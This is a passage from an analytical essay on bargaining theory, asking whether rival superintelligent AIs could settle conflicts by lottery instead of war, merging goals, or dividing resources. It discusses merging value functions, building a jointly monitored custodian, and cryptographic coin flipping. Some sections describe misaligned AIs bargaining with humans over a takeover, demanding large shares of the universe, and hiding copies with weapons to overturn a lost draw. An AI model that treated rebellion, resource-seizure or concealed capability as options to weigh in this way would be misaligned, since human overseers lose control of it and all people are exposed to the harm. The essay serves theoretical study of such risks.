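The traditional objection is that a trader could take their money. Before they hear about the job, they would pay a penny to replace the plan that ends in Boston with the one that ends in Atlanta. If the job falls through, they face a plain choice between the two cities, and they would pay another penny to switch to Boston. They would then have paid twice to return to their original plan.

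Garrabrant answers that the couple would refuse the second trade. They are happy to move to Atlanta because they still take into account the possible futures in which Bob got the job. He calls this being updateless, meaning they keep to the policy they chose before learning which future they were in. He would extend this to plans they never made, so if they had only discussed California and the job then disappeared, they should do whatever they would have agreed to in advance.

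*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay in defence of agents like these, traces the objection to a theorem that Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and if its choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. The couple reject the second requirement, which decision theorists call consequentialism. Edward McClennen defended this response in 1990 as "resolute choice". An alternative is sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what it will want later and makes only plans it will keep. A sophisticated couple would foresee choosing Boston if the job falls through, and would plan on that from the beginning. They would pay no pennies, but they would give up the plan they thought fairer.

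I think the money pump is weaker evidence than people often suppose that a group is irrational to prefer the coin flip, because it works only if the group keeps changing its plans.

 The harder question is what a group loses by never changing them.

### Choices that lower everybody's expectations

Critics of ex-ante prioritarianism, an ethical view that gives extra weight to people with poor prospects, object that it can recommend a sequence of choices that worsens everyone's prospects. The objection also applies to geometric rationality, which ranks lotteries by a geometric mean of expected utilities. This is equivalent to ranking them by a weighted sum of the logarithms of those expected utilities, which also gives extra weight to poor prospects.

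A footnote in Epstein and Segal illustrates the problem with an example. Two people have one indivisible unit of health and two units of money to share. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. The first unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and a second is worth 1 more. The group maximises the product of their expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. The winner then gets 12 and the loser gets 2, so each expects 7 before the toss.

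Suppose the coin has landed but nobody has handed out the money. If the group now applies its rule again, the original plan scores 12 × 2 = 24, while giving both units of money to the loser scores 10 × 3 = 30, so the group changes the plan. If it always does this, each person has an even chance of 10 or 3, for an expected 6.5 instead of 7. No outsider has to trick them into this loss. Sophisticated choice doesn't help either, unless they can hand out the money before the toss.

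Epstein and Segal avoid the loss by making the group remember the branch that did not happen. If person 1 wins the health, the group should stop maximising u₁u₂ and maximise

u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂,

where 12 and 2 are what person 2 and person 1 would have received if the coin had landed the other way. The original plan now scores 172 and the change scores 156, so the group keeps the plan. The same correction deals with the complaint that a group that likes coin flips would ignore each result and flip again forever. Once A has won a fair toss, A and B no longer have equal rights to the good.

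This repair works, but the group has to keep a record of everybody's past luck, and the group's choices depend on when the record begins. Two couples with the same tastes and the same options could rightly choose different cities because someone in one couple once missed out on a job.

### Counting the missed job as part of the outcome

One reply to Garrabrant is that the couple never violated independence, because "Atlanta" doesn't fully describe what they get. A merged Alice and Bob could use Bob's utilities if the offer comes and Alice's if it does not. They would then move to California in the first case and Atlanta in the second, and would maximise the expected value of a single utility function that depends on the offer. This is the same as choosing the weights at random, except that the job offer replaces the coin.

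The same reply works for Diamond's example. If losing by decree and losing a fair toss count as different outcomes, a government can prefer the toss without violating any axiom. Broome counted unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. *Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that the reply is partly right, but points out that it still has to be shown how to redescribe the outcomes, and whether any description fits the judgement about fairness without contradiction.

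This is difficult because the couple's preference depends on how likely the offer is. They prefer the plan with Atlanta only if the chance of an offer is above five-ninths, or about 56%. With a 20% chance they would choose Boston. The description of the outcome therefore has to include how likely the offer was, as well as the fact that Bob missed it. But if outcomes may contain the odds of everything that could have happened instead, no two lotteries ever share an outcome, and the independence axiom no longer rules out any preferences. The reply therefore keeps the axiom but removes most of its content, unless the parties really do care about the odds they faced. The two AIs care only about reaching 60%, so for them the redescription would be false.

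### A preference or a procedure?

Another reply is that a couple has no preferences. It has a procedure for making decisions, which economists call a social choice function, and there is no reason to expect procedures to behave like preferences. A group may have good practical reasons to use an inefficient procedure, such as making it harder for members to lie. On this view, Harsanyi's theorem describes what a group's preferences would have to be like if it had any, and calling the Nash product a kind of rationality only causes confusion.

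The critic who made this point was answering Garrabrant, who had asked whether Bob can have preferences if the couple cannot, and if so, why. Bob too may want several things that conflict, and he has to settle the conflict somehow. The question is fair, but it matters less for the two AIs, because as long as they remain separate, their agreement to use a lottery is the result of a procedure and doesn't need to satisfy independence. The issue returns only if they build an agent that must keep choosing by that procedure after they are gone.

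Side payments would also solve the couple's problem. If Bob could compensate Alice at a fixed rate, they should choose the option that maximises the sum of their utilities at that rate, and one should then compensate the other. Garrabrant accepts this, and says he chose a decision as large as where to live so that compensation would not be an obvious solution.

### Peitler's case against the coin

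Peitler instead keeps the axioms of expected utility for the group. He calls a bargaining solution rational if some expected-utility maximiser would make the same choices. Under his central axiom, "no benefit of randomization", when lotteries become available in a problem that had none, the solution must still select every outcome it selected before, though it may select lotteries as well.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both fail this test. In the earlier example, the victories are worth (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1). Without lotteries, the Nash solution selects both victories, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects 0.4 for each side. When lotteries are allowed, both solutions select only the fair coin flip.

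Peitler combines this axiom with scale invariance, efficiency (every selected outcome must lie on the Pareto frontier) and three further axioms:

- Convexity: if lotteries are available and the solution selects two outcomes, it also selects every lottery between them.
- Weak symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, so does the set of selected outcomes.
- Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing some outcomes doesn't change which of the others the solution selects, provided that a selected outcome remains and each party's best possible result stays the same.

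Only one solution, which Peitler calls relative utilitarian, satisfies all six axioms. It sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and to 1 at the best result that party could get, then maximises the sum. The Nash solution satisfies every axiom except "no benefit of randomization", so the choice between the two depends on whether one accepts that axiom.

The proof for two parties starts with a symmetric problem in which the efficient outcomes are (1, x) and (x, 1). By weak symmetry and efficiency, the solution selects both. It must still select both when lotteries become available, and by convexity it also selects the whole line between them, where the utilities add up to 1 + x. Any other problem can be rescaled to fit inside one of these, with x chosen so that its outcomes with the highest sum of utilities lie on the line. By weak independence, the solution selects those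 outcomes.

In the running example, each AI can gain at most 0.25 over war. A draw that gives paperclips a chance p therefore scores

(p − 0.45)/0.25 + (0.70 − p)/0.25 = 1,

whatever p is. The relative utilitarian solution accepts every draw from 45% to 70% and offers no help in choosing between them. Peitler also describes a version with unequal weights, to represent bargaining power, but any inequality moves the answer to one end of the range and gives one AI the entire benefit of avoiding war. The sensitivity to small differences comes back as well. If a paperclip victory is worth 0.41 to the staple AI instead of 0.40, the sums are 1.41 and 1.40, and paperclips win for certain even though a lottery is available.

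The ties also cause a problem in negotiation. Peitler proves that with two parties, no bargaining game has exactly the relative utilitarian outcomes as its equilibria in every problem. If total victory for either side is an equilibrium, both sides can play the strategies with which they would have won. Neither then gets anything, and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium, although it isn't a relative utilitarian outcome. His own game therefore reaches only the relative utilitarian outcomes that are strictly better than disagreement for everybody.

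### Three explanations of the coin's appeal

Peitler thinks the coin attracts people for reasons unrelated to preferring a lottery as such. People may care about the procedure and feel better about a public toss, whether they win or lose. To set this aside, he asks us to imagine a toss held in secret. A coin is also the obvious way to break a tie, and a rational arbitrator may use one when the main principles leave several outcomes equally good. Finally, a coin stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend.

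Guarding against partiality is an old reason for using lotteries. Epstein and Segal mention an 1841 case in which a seaman named Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because no other method would guard against partiality. Peitler excludes this reason because his theory is about what an unbiased arbitrator should do. He also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. That is weak evidence about coin flips, since arbitrators usually have to find out who is in the right, and the two sides seldom have equal claims.

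The two AIs want a coin flip because each can refuse the other's victory and go to war. The explanations above are plausible for an arbitrator with one kidney and two patients, but they don't apply to the AIs. Neither AI cares about procedure or regards the two victories as tied, and there is no arbitrator to distrust.

Peitler's axiom of "no benefit of randomization" doesn't imply that the group is irrational to prefer the coin flip. His theory covers only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than disagreement, and every sure outcome in the running example leaves at least one AI worse off than war. Without lotteries, the solution has no agreement to select, so the axiom has nothing to apply to. The lottery's benefit is that it makes agreement possible, and an arbitrator who can impose a result never needs agreement.

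### Tossing the coin before the agent exists

If the AIs hold the draw before building the successor, it seems that no agent has to prefer a lottery to all of its outcomes. Before the draw, each AI prefers its own victory to the draw and the draw to war. After the draw, the successor wants either paperclips or staples, so it has no reason to prefer a lottery between them. Only the pair, which need not be an agent, chose the draw over both victories.

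The pair is also hard to exploit, so long as every change to the agreement requires both signatures. After a draw that paperclips have won, the staple AI would gladly pay for another toss, but the paperclip AI will refuse. The same rule protects the groups in the earlier examples. The person who won the health would not agree to give up the money, and Alice would not agree to switch to Boston. Their vetoes keep the plan in place without anybody having to remember forgone possibilities or adopt an updateless decision theory. (A veto over changes to a contract does not stop a party from breaking it, which is a separate problem.)

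Between the handover and the construction of the new agent, something still has to hold the resources and follow the result of the coin flip. A simple mechanism with no preferences could do this. If the AIs instead gave the job to a powerful agent with its own goals, they would again be relying on it to carry out a coin flip that it has no reason to want.

When the frontier is smooth, the successor may need a second objective to break ties. Such an agent satisfies independence but violates another axiom, continuity, which says roughly that tiny changes in the odds should not reverse a strict preference. In Peitler's example, an arbitrator dividing a dollar between two people breaks ties in favour of person 1, who therefore gets the dollar. If a risky technology can instead pay person 2 a dollar for certain and person 1 a dollar with probability λ, the arbitrator prefers it for every λ above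 zero, however small, but at exactly zero goes back to giving person 1 the dollar. Such agents are odd, but two parties can get very close to the same bargain without one.

Tossing the coin first therefore answers Dai's worry about two AIs that start out separate and can settle everything in one draw. It helps less with an agent that has had conflicting goals from the beginning, as Garrabrant thinks people have, because there was no earlier time when a toss could have settled which goal would control the agent.

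## Would a lottery serve rival AI systems better than war or a blended goal?

Two AI systems that start out separate could settle their conflict by lottery, but in the best-known proposal for such a meeting, they merge their goals instead. The blogger Scott Alexander described this arrangement between rival superintelligent systems in 2018 and called it a value handshake. In his story, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two meet in the middle. Both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war and the thumbtack AI a 40% chance. Instead of fighting, each replaces its own program with an agreed successor that tries to turn the universe into a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

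### Alexander's reasons for merging

Alexander gave several reasons not to fight. Each AI risks destruction, and even the winner would have to use resources for weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. A hard-won victory could leave the winner vulnerable to a third party. The losing superintelligence might also spite the winner by doing something terrible, such as destroying the universe. Both superintelligences might also be able to predict who would win and how, which would make the war pointless.

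This last reason is hard to reconcile with the 60-40 odds, because if both AIs can predict the winner, the odds are 100 to 0. A merger in proportion to strength would then give the weaker AI nothing, though it would still have some bargaining power as long as defeating it would take a lot of resources.

The AIs could also avoid war with a treaty that gave each of them part of the universe. Alexander thought a merger would be better if they trusted each other. Some resources might be better for making paperclips and others for making thumbtacks, and a single agent with both goals could put each to its best use without trading. A merged agent would also present a united front to outsiders. The winner of a lottery would too, because it would control everything, but only the blended goal offers the gain from matching resources to uses. The size of that gain depends on what the blend means.

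Ten years earlier, Dai had suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily combine into one agent. He was more specific than Alexander about that agent's goal, saying it would maximise a weighted sum.

### Three meanings of "60-40"

A 60-40 mix could be a division of resources, with 60% going to paperclips and 40% to the other product. It could be a sum of the two utilities, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Or it could be a lottery that gives paperclips a 60% chance of getting everything. Alexander wrote of converting the universe into the two products in a 60-40 mix, which suggests a division. But Alexander also wrote of sharing the parents' values in proportion to their strength, which suggests a weighted sum.

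The table shows what each version is worth to the paperclip AI and the staple AI, in that order, if all resources are equally good for both products. As before, getting everything is worth 1 to each AI and getting nothing is worth 0.

| Meaning of "60-40" | Value proportional to share | Value equal to square root of share | Nothing below 60% has value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.77, 0.63) | (1, 0) |
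| Weighted sum | (1, 0) | (0.83, 0.55) | (1, 0) |
| Lottery | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) |

Suppose a war has a three-quarters chance of leaving the whole universe to the winner and a one-quarter chance of destroying everything. War is then worth (0.45, 0.30) in every column, and the staple AI would rather fight than accept any agreement worth (1, 0).

If each AI's utility is proportional to its share, the division and the lottery are worth the same to both AIs. A successor that maximizes the weighted sum, with weights of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for staples, would devote everything to paperclips, even if its makers intended a 60-40 division. If the staple AI's utility scale ran from 0 to 2, the same weights would devote everything to staples.

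With Dai's 60% thresholds, a division in proportion to strength also fails. The paperclip AI gets exactly the 60% it needs, but the staple AI gets 40%, which is worthless to it. If the paperclip AI's chance of winning the war were 59% instead of 60%, neither AI would get enough. Only the lottery gives both AIs more than they expect from war.

With square-root values, the lottery is better than war for both AIs, but both would prefer the division or the weighted sum, which gives paperclips about 69% of the universe.

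The lottery is worth the same in every column because its value depends only on what each AI thinks of getting everything or nothing. This makes it useful when each party knows little about how the other values partial shares. The parties also don't need to put their utilities on a common scale, or even have explicit utility functions to add together, since the winner can keep the goals it already has. A successor with a blended goal needs a rule for trading one parent's success against the other's. But if the parties use a lottery out of ignorance, they may miss a much better division.

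### When resources differ

The weighted sum can still work, given Alexander's point about resources. Suppose the universe contains many sites, ranging evenly from those good only for paperclips to those good only for staples. Let x be a site's position in this range, from 0 to 1. The site can make paperclips at a rate of 2(1 − x) or staples at a rate of 2x. If every site made the same product, the total output would be 1. We can assume that each AI values its product in proportion to the amount.

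If paperclips get every site up to position t and staples get the rest, the totals are

paperclips: 2t − t²

staples: 1 − t².

A successor that gives paperclips a weight w switches from paperclips to staples at x = w, where w × 2(1 − x) equals (1 − w) × 2x. With w = 0.6, it uses the 60% of sites best suited to paperclips for paperclips and the other 40% for staples, so in this case the weights do produce a 60-40 division of resources. The result is worth 0.84 to the paperclip AI and 0.64 to the staple AI, while a 60-40 lottery is worth only 0.60 and 0.40. The lottery is worth less to both because the winner makes its product even at the many sites much better suited to the other product.

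For a weighted sum to work, the differences between sites have to be fairly large. With weights of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for staples, the successor makes staples at a site only if the site is more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as good for staples as for paperclips. Suppose instead that the best site for staples could produce 1.1 units of staples or 0.9 of paperclips, and that these outputs were reversed at the best site for paperclips. No site would reach 1.5, so the successor would make paperclips everywhere. Two AIs therefore need to know how much their resources differ before they rely on a weighted sum.

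A treaty could achieve the same specialisation as the successor by giving the paperclip AI the 60% of sites it can use best. The advantage of merging over a treaty is that the merged agent can reassign sites as it learns more about them, while two separate AIs would have to negotiate each change.

Large differences could remove the conflict between two AIs with thresholds. If each wanted 60% of the most the universe could yield of its product, an outcome that gave them 0.84 and 0.64 of those maximums would satisfy both. Dai's AIs want 60% of the universe itself, so these differences wouldn't remove their conflict.

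The case for a weighted sum is strongest when the parties have very different opportunities. Oesterheld argues that civilisations in distant parts of the universe or multiverse can get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utilities. With different weights, one AI might make 1 unit of paperclips at a site that could produce 3 units of staples, while another makes 1 unit of staples at a site that could produce 3 units of paperclips. If they switched products, they would make 3 units of each instead of 1. AIs that use the same weights never miss an exchange like this, because no single pair of weights would make both original choices optimal. But if every site is equally good for both products, there is nothing to exchange, and AIs that share unequal weights will all make the same product.

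### War as a costly lottery

Specialisation cannot help when the whole prize has to go to one side. Fearon listed indivisible issues as one of three reasons why rational states might go to war. He found this reason less convincing than the other two, partly because states could in principle alternate between outcomes or choose one at random. He cited evidence that Mafia bosses had avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

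States seem to find such arrangements harder. A dispute over the Spanish throne helped to cause the Franco-Prussian War, and Fearon doubted that anybody had thought of letting the rival candidates take turns, with perhaps three years for one and then one year for the other. The idea would have violated too many conventions to work. Taking turns would also suit the two AIs badly. It would work only if they cared how long their targets were met, and at each change they would have to melt down many of the universe's paperclips to make staples, or the reverse.

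Powell argued that indivisible issues do not explain war at all, because war is itself a lottery. It gives the whole prize to one side at random and destroys some of it on the way. If the first side wins with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, war is worth p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d), as before. If the two sides instead hold a lottery with the same odds and no fighting, it is worth p and 1 − p. The gains are

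p − p(1 − d) = pd

(1 − p) − (1 − p)(1 − d) = (1 − p)d.

Both sides gain from the lottery as long as war is destructive and each has some chance of winning. In the running example, the 60-40 draw is worth (0.60, 0.40), compared with (0.45, 0.30) from war.

The argument also covers conflicts in which the sides might exchange offers, threaten each other and fight only some of the time. It depends only on each side's chance of winning and how much of the prize that side would expect to lose if it won. A lottery with the same chances of success avoids those losses. Powell compared this to two parties in a contract dispute who choose binding arbitration because it gives them about the same chances as a lawsuit and costs less. He assumed that both sides agree on the odds.

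### Parties that like risk

Fearon's proof that some peaceful division is always better than war assumed that neither side likes risk for its own sake. Powell's argument doesn't need this assumption, and he credited Fearon with pointing this out to him. Let u(s) be the first side's utility from a share s of the prize. War gives it 1 − d of the prize with probability p and otherwise nothing, while the lottery gives it the whole prize with the same probability. The difference in expected utility is

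p × [u(1) − u(1 − d)],

which is positive whenever the side prefers the whole prize to the damaged one. Whether its utility function curves up or down makes no difference.

Suppose each side values a share s at s², the first side would win a war with probability 0.6, and war always destroys a quarter of the prize. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.75² = 0.34 to the first side and 0.4 × 0.75² = 0.23 to the second. To do as well with a guaranteed share, the first side would need about 58% of the prize and the second about 47%. These add up to more than 100%, so no division is as good as war for both sides. But a 60-40 lottery for the whole prize is worth 0.60 to the first side and 0.40 to the second, which is much better than war for both.

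A party that likes risk may find war attractive because it is a gamble, but the lottery offers the same odds of winning a better prize. The argument holds even if the parties don't maximise expected utility, as long as they prefer a better prize at the same odds.

The argument for a lottery requires the destruction to matter to the winner. If every war left enough for the winner to reach its 60% target, Dai's AIs would have no reason to prefer a 60-40 lottery to fighting. The argument also fails for parties that enjoy fighting, a case Fearon set aside as well.

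### Why the Nash lottery has different odds

If Alexander's 60-40 mix means a lottery, it is the same lottery as Powell's. But the Nash bargaining solution gives paperclips a 57.5% chance instead of 60%. Powell only needed to show that at least one agreement is better than war for both sides, and he did not claim that they would choose the 60-40 lottery.

Both lotteries save the 0.25 that war would waste on average, but they divide it differently. Powell's lottery gives each AI back its own expected loss from destruction. The paperclip AI is more likely to win the war, so it would lose more on average if the war ruined the prize. It therefore gets 0.15 of the savings, and the staple AI gets 0.10. Nash's solution divides the savings equally, giving each AI 0.125.

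| Paperclip AI's chance of winning a war | Chance that the prize survives | Value of war | Odds in Powell's lottery | Odds in the Nash lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | (0.45, 0.30) | 60–40 | 57.5–42.5 |
| 60% | 25% | (0.15, 0.10) | 60–40 | 52.5–47.5 |
| 80% | 75% | (0.60, 0.15) | 80–20 | 72.5–27.5 |
| 100% | 75% | (0.75, 0) | 100–0 | 87.5–12.5 |

The two lotteries have the same odds if the AIs are equally strong or war does no damage. Otherwise, if the prize is equally likely to survive whoever wins, Nash's solution gives the weaker side better odds than the other lottery does, and the difference grows the more destructive the war would be.

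In the last row, both AIs can predict the winner. Powell's lottery then gives the staple AI no chance, the same as war, so it has no positive reason to agree. Nash's solution gives it a 12.5% chance, because the paperclip AI would lose a quarter of its chances by fighting and can give up some of that amount to avoid war and still be better off.

Powell's odds are simpler to work out, since the AIs have to agree only on who would probably win, not on how much damage the war would do. This could make 60-40 a natural choice if they are sure of their relative strength but have little idea what a war would destroy. But these odds ignore a side's ability to do damage.

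The choice of odds can matter a lot if one side would use scorched-earth tactics, as Alexander worries. Suppose the paperclip AI would do more damage than the staple AI if it were losing, so that the prize survives a paperclip victory 90% of the time but a staple victory only 50% of the time. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the paperclip AI and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the staple AI. Powell's lottery still has odds of 60 to 40, so the paperclip AI gains only 0.06 over war while the staple AI gains 0.20. Nash's solution raises the odds to 67 to 33, so each gains 0.13. A rule based only on the chance of victory would not reward the paperclip AI for its capacity to do harm, but the paperclip AI may reject that rule if it thinks it can get more.

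### Deals in fiction and deals with humans

The value handshake is a thought experiment with no observed cases. Alexander introduced it in an April Fools' Day essay in which superintelligences in many universes merge their values and end up as something like God. The Mafia lotteries are evidence that dangerous rivals can sometimes settle a dispute at random, but the families drew lots for one contract after another, so no single draw decided everything.

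In fictional scenarios, rival AIs tend to divide resources rather than hold a lottery for them. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the United States has a stronger superintelligence than China, whose AI is misaligned. The Chinese AI agrees to cooperate in return for some resources in deep space. A reader's comment on the 2026 scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* describes a treaty that limits one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, with human institutions distributing the rest. These deals make sense if the AIs value resources roughly in proportion to their amount, because a division is then worth about as much to them as a lottery, and no side ends up with nothing. The stories are not evidence about what AIs would actually do.

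The same is true of deals between AIs and humans. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers a misaligned AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 50% chance of taking over. Rebellion is worth as much to it as half of the universe, so humans would have to offer it more than half to prevent one. A lottery would not let humans offer less, because the AI would demand a better than even chance of getting everything. If a rebellion would destroy a quarter of the universe whoever won, the AI would accept any share above 37.5%, or any chance above 37.5% of getting the whole universe. Humans who would hate to lose everything should offer a share rather than a lottery.

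An AI with a threshold is different, because it would not cooperate in return for a share below its target. Powell's argument implies that some lottery would still be better than war for both it and the humans, provided that both have some chance of winning and would lose something by fighting. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model of war to conflicts between humans and AI with broadly human abilities. He expects the main difficulties to be poor information and the parties' inability to commit to an agreement. Powell also concluded that when an issue is indivisible, the real obstacle is commitment, since the side that loses the draw may still fight.

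## What would make the losing side accept the result?

Suppose the two AIs hold the 57.5% draw and paperclips win. The staple AI expects 0 if it accepts the result and 0.30 if it fights, so it fights. If staples had won, the paperclip AI would have fought too, since it would have expected 0 from accepting and 0.45 from fighting. Both AIs can work out in advance that either result leads to war, so the draw is worth no more to them than war.

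Both AIs prefer a lottery to war only until they know the result. The loser is then left with a utility of 0, so even a 1% chance of winning a war gives it a reason to start one. Threats of punishment don't help, because neither AI can do worse than 0. An ordinary division is much easier to keep. If both AIs valued their shares in proportion to size and the staple AI received 42.5% of the universe for certain, it would still have more after the deal than the 0.30 it could expect from war.

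A consolation prize could help if it were worth more to the loser than war. If losing left each AI with something worth 0.4, and war were still worth 0.45 to the paperclip AI and 0.30 to the staple AI, the staple AI would accept defeat but the paperclip AI would not.

### Indivisibility as a commitment problem

Powell's lottery without fighting removes indivisible issues from Fearon's list of reasons for war, leaving private information and the inability to make binding promises. States don't use such a lottery because they cannot commit to the result. His comparison with arbitration therefore holds only if the arbitration is binding, since arbitration has little to offer when the losing party can still go to court or ignore the ruling. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) agree that a weighted coin flip would settle an indivisible dispute without the losses of war, and that states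 could not credibly promise to respect the result.

A promise can also fail before the draw takes place. Suppose the AIs agree to hold it next year, and the paperclip AI is growing stronger in the meantime. When the day comes, it can refuse any odds worse than its new prospects in a war. If its chance of winning has risen from 0.6 to 0.6 + D, war is worth 0.75(0.6 + D) to it, so the staple AI can hope for at most

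1 − 0.75(0.6 + D) = 0.55 − 0.75D.

This is less than the 0.30 it would get by attacking now if D is more than one-third. Powell derives the same threshold for two patient states that bargain over territory year after year. The declining state attacks if its rival's chance of victory is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction that war destroys. This can happen even if neither state is mistaken about anything. The AIs should therefore hold the draw early, or at least before either expects a large change in strength.

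If the loser had no hope of winning a war, either of Dai's two AIs would accept the result, but not every agent would. Spaniel and colleagues describe the Tamil Tigers, who lost the Sri Lankan civil war but governed their own territory for more than two decades while it lasted. In Spaniel and colleagues' model, each side keeps a share of the disputed good until the war ends, so an impatient state with a large share may fight even when it is certain to lose. An AI that wanted as many staples as possible this century could resist for the same reason. Dai's staple AI could gain this way only if it held 60% of the universe and cared about holding it temporarily.

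### Handing over the means to fight

The loser has to give up its means of fighting before it knows that it has lost. It could do so by giving its assets to a third AI, as in Dai's mergers. Tim Freeman proposed a way, which Dai called secure joint construction, for two AIs to build that third AI without trusting each other.

Freeman's original problem was how one AI could prove to another what program it runs. Showing the other AI a file isn't proof, since the file may be fake. Instead, the first AI agrees to be replaced. Both AIs watch a new machine being built and check that it runs the stated program. The first AI then gives the new machine all its resources and shuts down.

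To carry out a lottery, the two AIs could use the same method to build a custodian:

1. They agree on the odds and on the custodian's program.
2. They build the custodian at a site that both can monitor.
3. Each transfers its resources to the custodian.
4. The custodian makes the draw and gives everything to the winner, or to a new agent with the winner's goal.

The obvious time to cheat is the third step, when the paperclip AI could keep its own resources while the staple AI transfers its resources, hoping to win without a war. Dai's answer was to program the new machine to carry out the agreement only if both AIs transfer. If only one does, the machine acts exactly as that AI would have acted.

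If the machine can fight as well as the AI it replaces, then a transfer of resources by only one AI leads to the same war as no transfer, worth 0.45 to one AI and 0.30 to the other. If both transfer their resources, the draw goes ahead, which is worth 0.575 and 0.425. Neither AI can lose by transferring, and each gains if the other does too. They could still get stuck if both expect the other to hold back, because neither would gain by going first. If the draw came before the transfers, the AI that lost it would have a good reason to hold back.

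Game theorists study a related idea called program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Players submit programs to act for them instead of choosing actions themselves. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld explains that each program receives the other's source code as input and can use it to decide whether to cooperate. Tennenholtz's example cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Two AIs could similarly submit programs that respect the draw only if the other program is identical. But the theory assumes that the submitted programs will control what happens, and joint construction is an attempt to make that true.

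This still assumes that somebody could build such a machine. The AIs may be too far apart to monitor the same site. Each would also have to be sure that the other had handed over everything, because a hidden copy of the staple AI with a few weapons would have a strong reason to use them after losing the lottery.

The arrangement can still be worthwhile if it isn't perfectly secure. Suppose the staple AI has hidden enough to have a 20% chance of overturning a defeat. The paperclip AI then expects 0.575 × 0.8 = 0.46, which is still slightly better than war. If that chance were above about 22%, the paperclip AI would prefer to fight from the start.

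If the custodian cannot take over the fighting after a one-sided transfer, the AIs can hand over their resources in small, alternating instalments. Before the draw, the paperclip AI will keep handing over resources as long as war is worth less than 0.575 to it, and the staple AI will do so as long as war is worth less than 0.425 to it. If a war would still leave the winner with a 75% chance of reaching its target, the instalments must keep the paperclip AI's chance of winning the war between about 43% and 77%. Towards the end, the custodian has far more resources than either AI, so an AI that backed out would achieve little.

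### A coin that neither side can rig

The AIs also need a fair draw. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagines Alice and Bob, a newly divorced couple in different cities who want to decide who gets the car. If Alice tosses a coin and Bob calls heads over the telephone, she can tell him he lost however the coin landed.

Blum's solution uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the simplest version, Alice chooses a whole number x and sends Bob f(x). Bob cannot work out from f(x) whether x is odd or even, so he has to guess. Alice then reveals x, and Bob checks that it gives the value she sent. She cannot change her number after hearing the guess, because no other number gives the same f(x). Bob wins if he guessed correctly.

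This requires a function that hides even the smallest clue about x, and Blum was not sure that one existed. His full protocol uses multiplication instead. Bob publishes a number n, the product of two large primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Alice picks x and sends the remainder when x² is divided by n. Four numbers give this remainder. Each has a label, called the Jacobi symbol, that is easy to compute for anyone who knows that number. Two of the labels are +1 and two are −1. Bob has to guess the label of x.

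With n = 3 × 7 = 21, for example, Alice might choose 2 and send its square, 4. The squares of 2, 5, 16 and 19 all leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 21. The labels of 2 and 19 are −1, and those of 5 and 16 are +1, so Bob can't tell which label Alice's number has. If he correctly guesses −1, Alice would want to claim she chose 5. But anyone who knows both 2 and 5 can subtract them to get 3, a factor of 21. Cheating is therefore as hard as factoring n, which is trivial for 21 but very hard for large numbers.

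*A Crash Course to Coin Flipping* (Laur, 2008) gives a more general form. One party commits to a bit (0 or 1) by sending a message that hides it but prevents any later change. The other party replies with a bit of its own. The first then reveals its bit, and the result is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. To give paperclips a 57.5% chance, the AIs could instead use whole numbers from 0 to 999, add them, and subtract 1,000 if the total is 1,000 or more. Paperclips win if the result is below 575. An AI can be sure the draw is fair as long as it chooses its own number at random and keeps it hidden until the other's is fixed.

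Laur's guarantee doesn't cover strategies that stop the protocol early. The party that commits first learns the result before it has to reveal its number, so it can refuse to finish if it has lost. Suppose the paperclip AI refuses to finish and goes to war whenever it loses, while the staple AI always accepts defeat. The draw is then worth 0.575 + 0.425 × 0.45 = 0.77 to the paperclip AI and 0.425 × 0.30 = 0.13 to the staple AI. Blum relied on a court to force a reluctant party to finish, and suggested thinking of the judge as a computer. The custodian could take the judge's place by treating a refusal to reveal as a defeat, but only if it already holds the resources.

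Two superintelligent AIs may also doubt that any code is secure against the other. Blum believed that a thousand of the fastest computers of 1980 could not factor a 160-digit number in five years, and researchers have since factored longer ones. But if the AIs have built a custodian that both trust, they hardly need cryptography. Each can privately give the custodian a number, and the custodian can add the two to get a fair coin flip, which is the easier part of the problem.

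### Why the whole universe should depend on one draw

Dai's AIs would do badly if the universe were divided into many regions with a separate draw for each. If 100 equal regions were assigned by separate fair coin flips, each AI would get about half of them, and a given AI would get the 60 it needs only about 2.8% of the time. Both would fail in more than 94% of cases.

| Equal regions, each assigned by a fair coin | Chance that a given AI reaches 60% |
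|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 25 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.8% |

Biased coins don't solve this. If each of the 100 regions goes to paperclips with probability 0.575, the paperclip AI reaches its target about 34% of the time and the staple AI almost never does, so both would rather fight.

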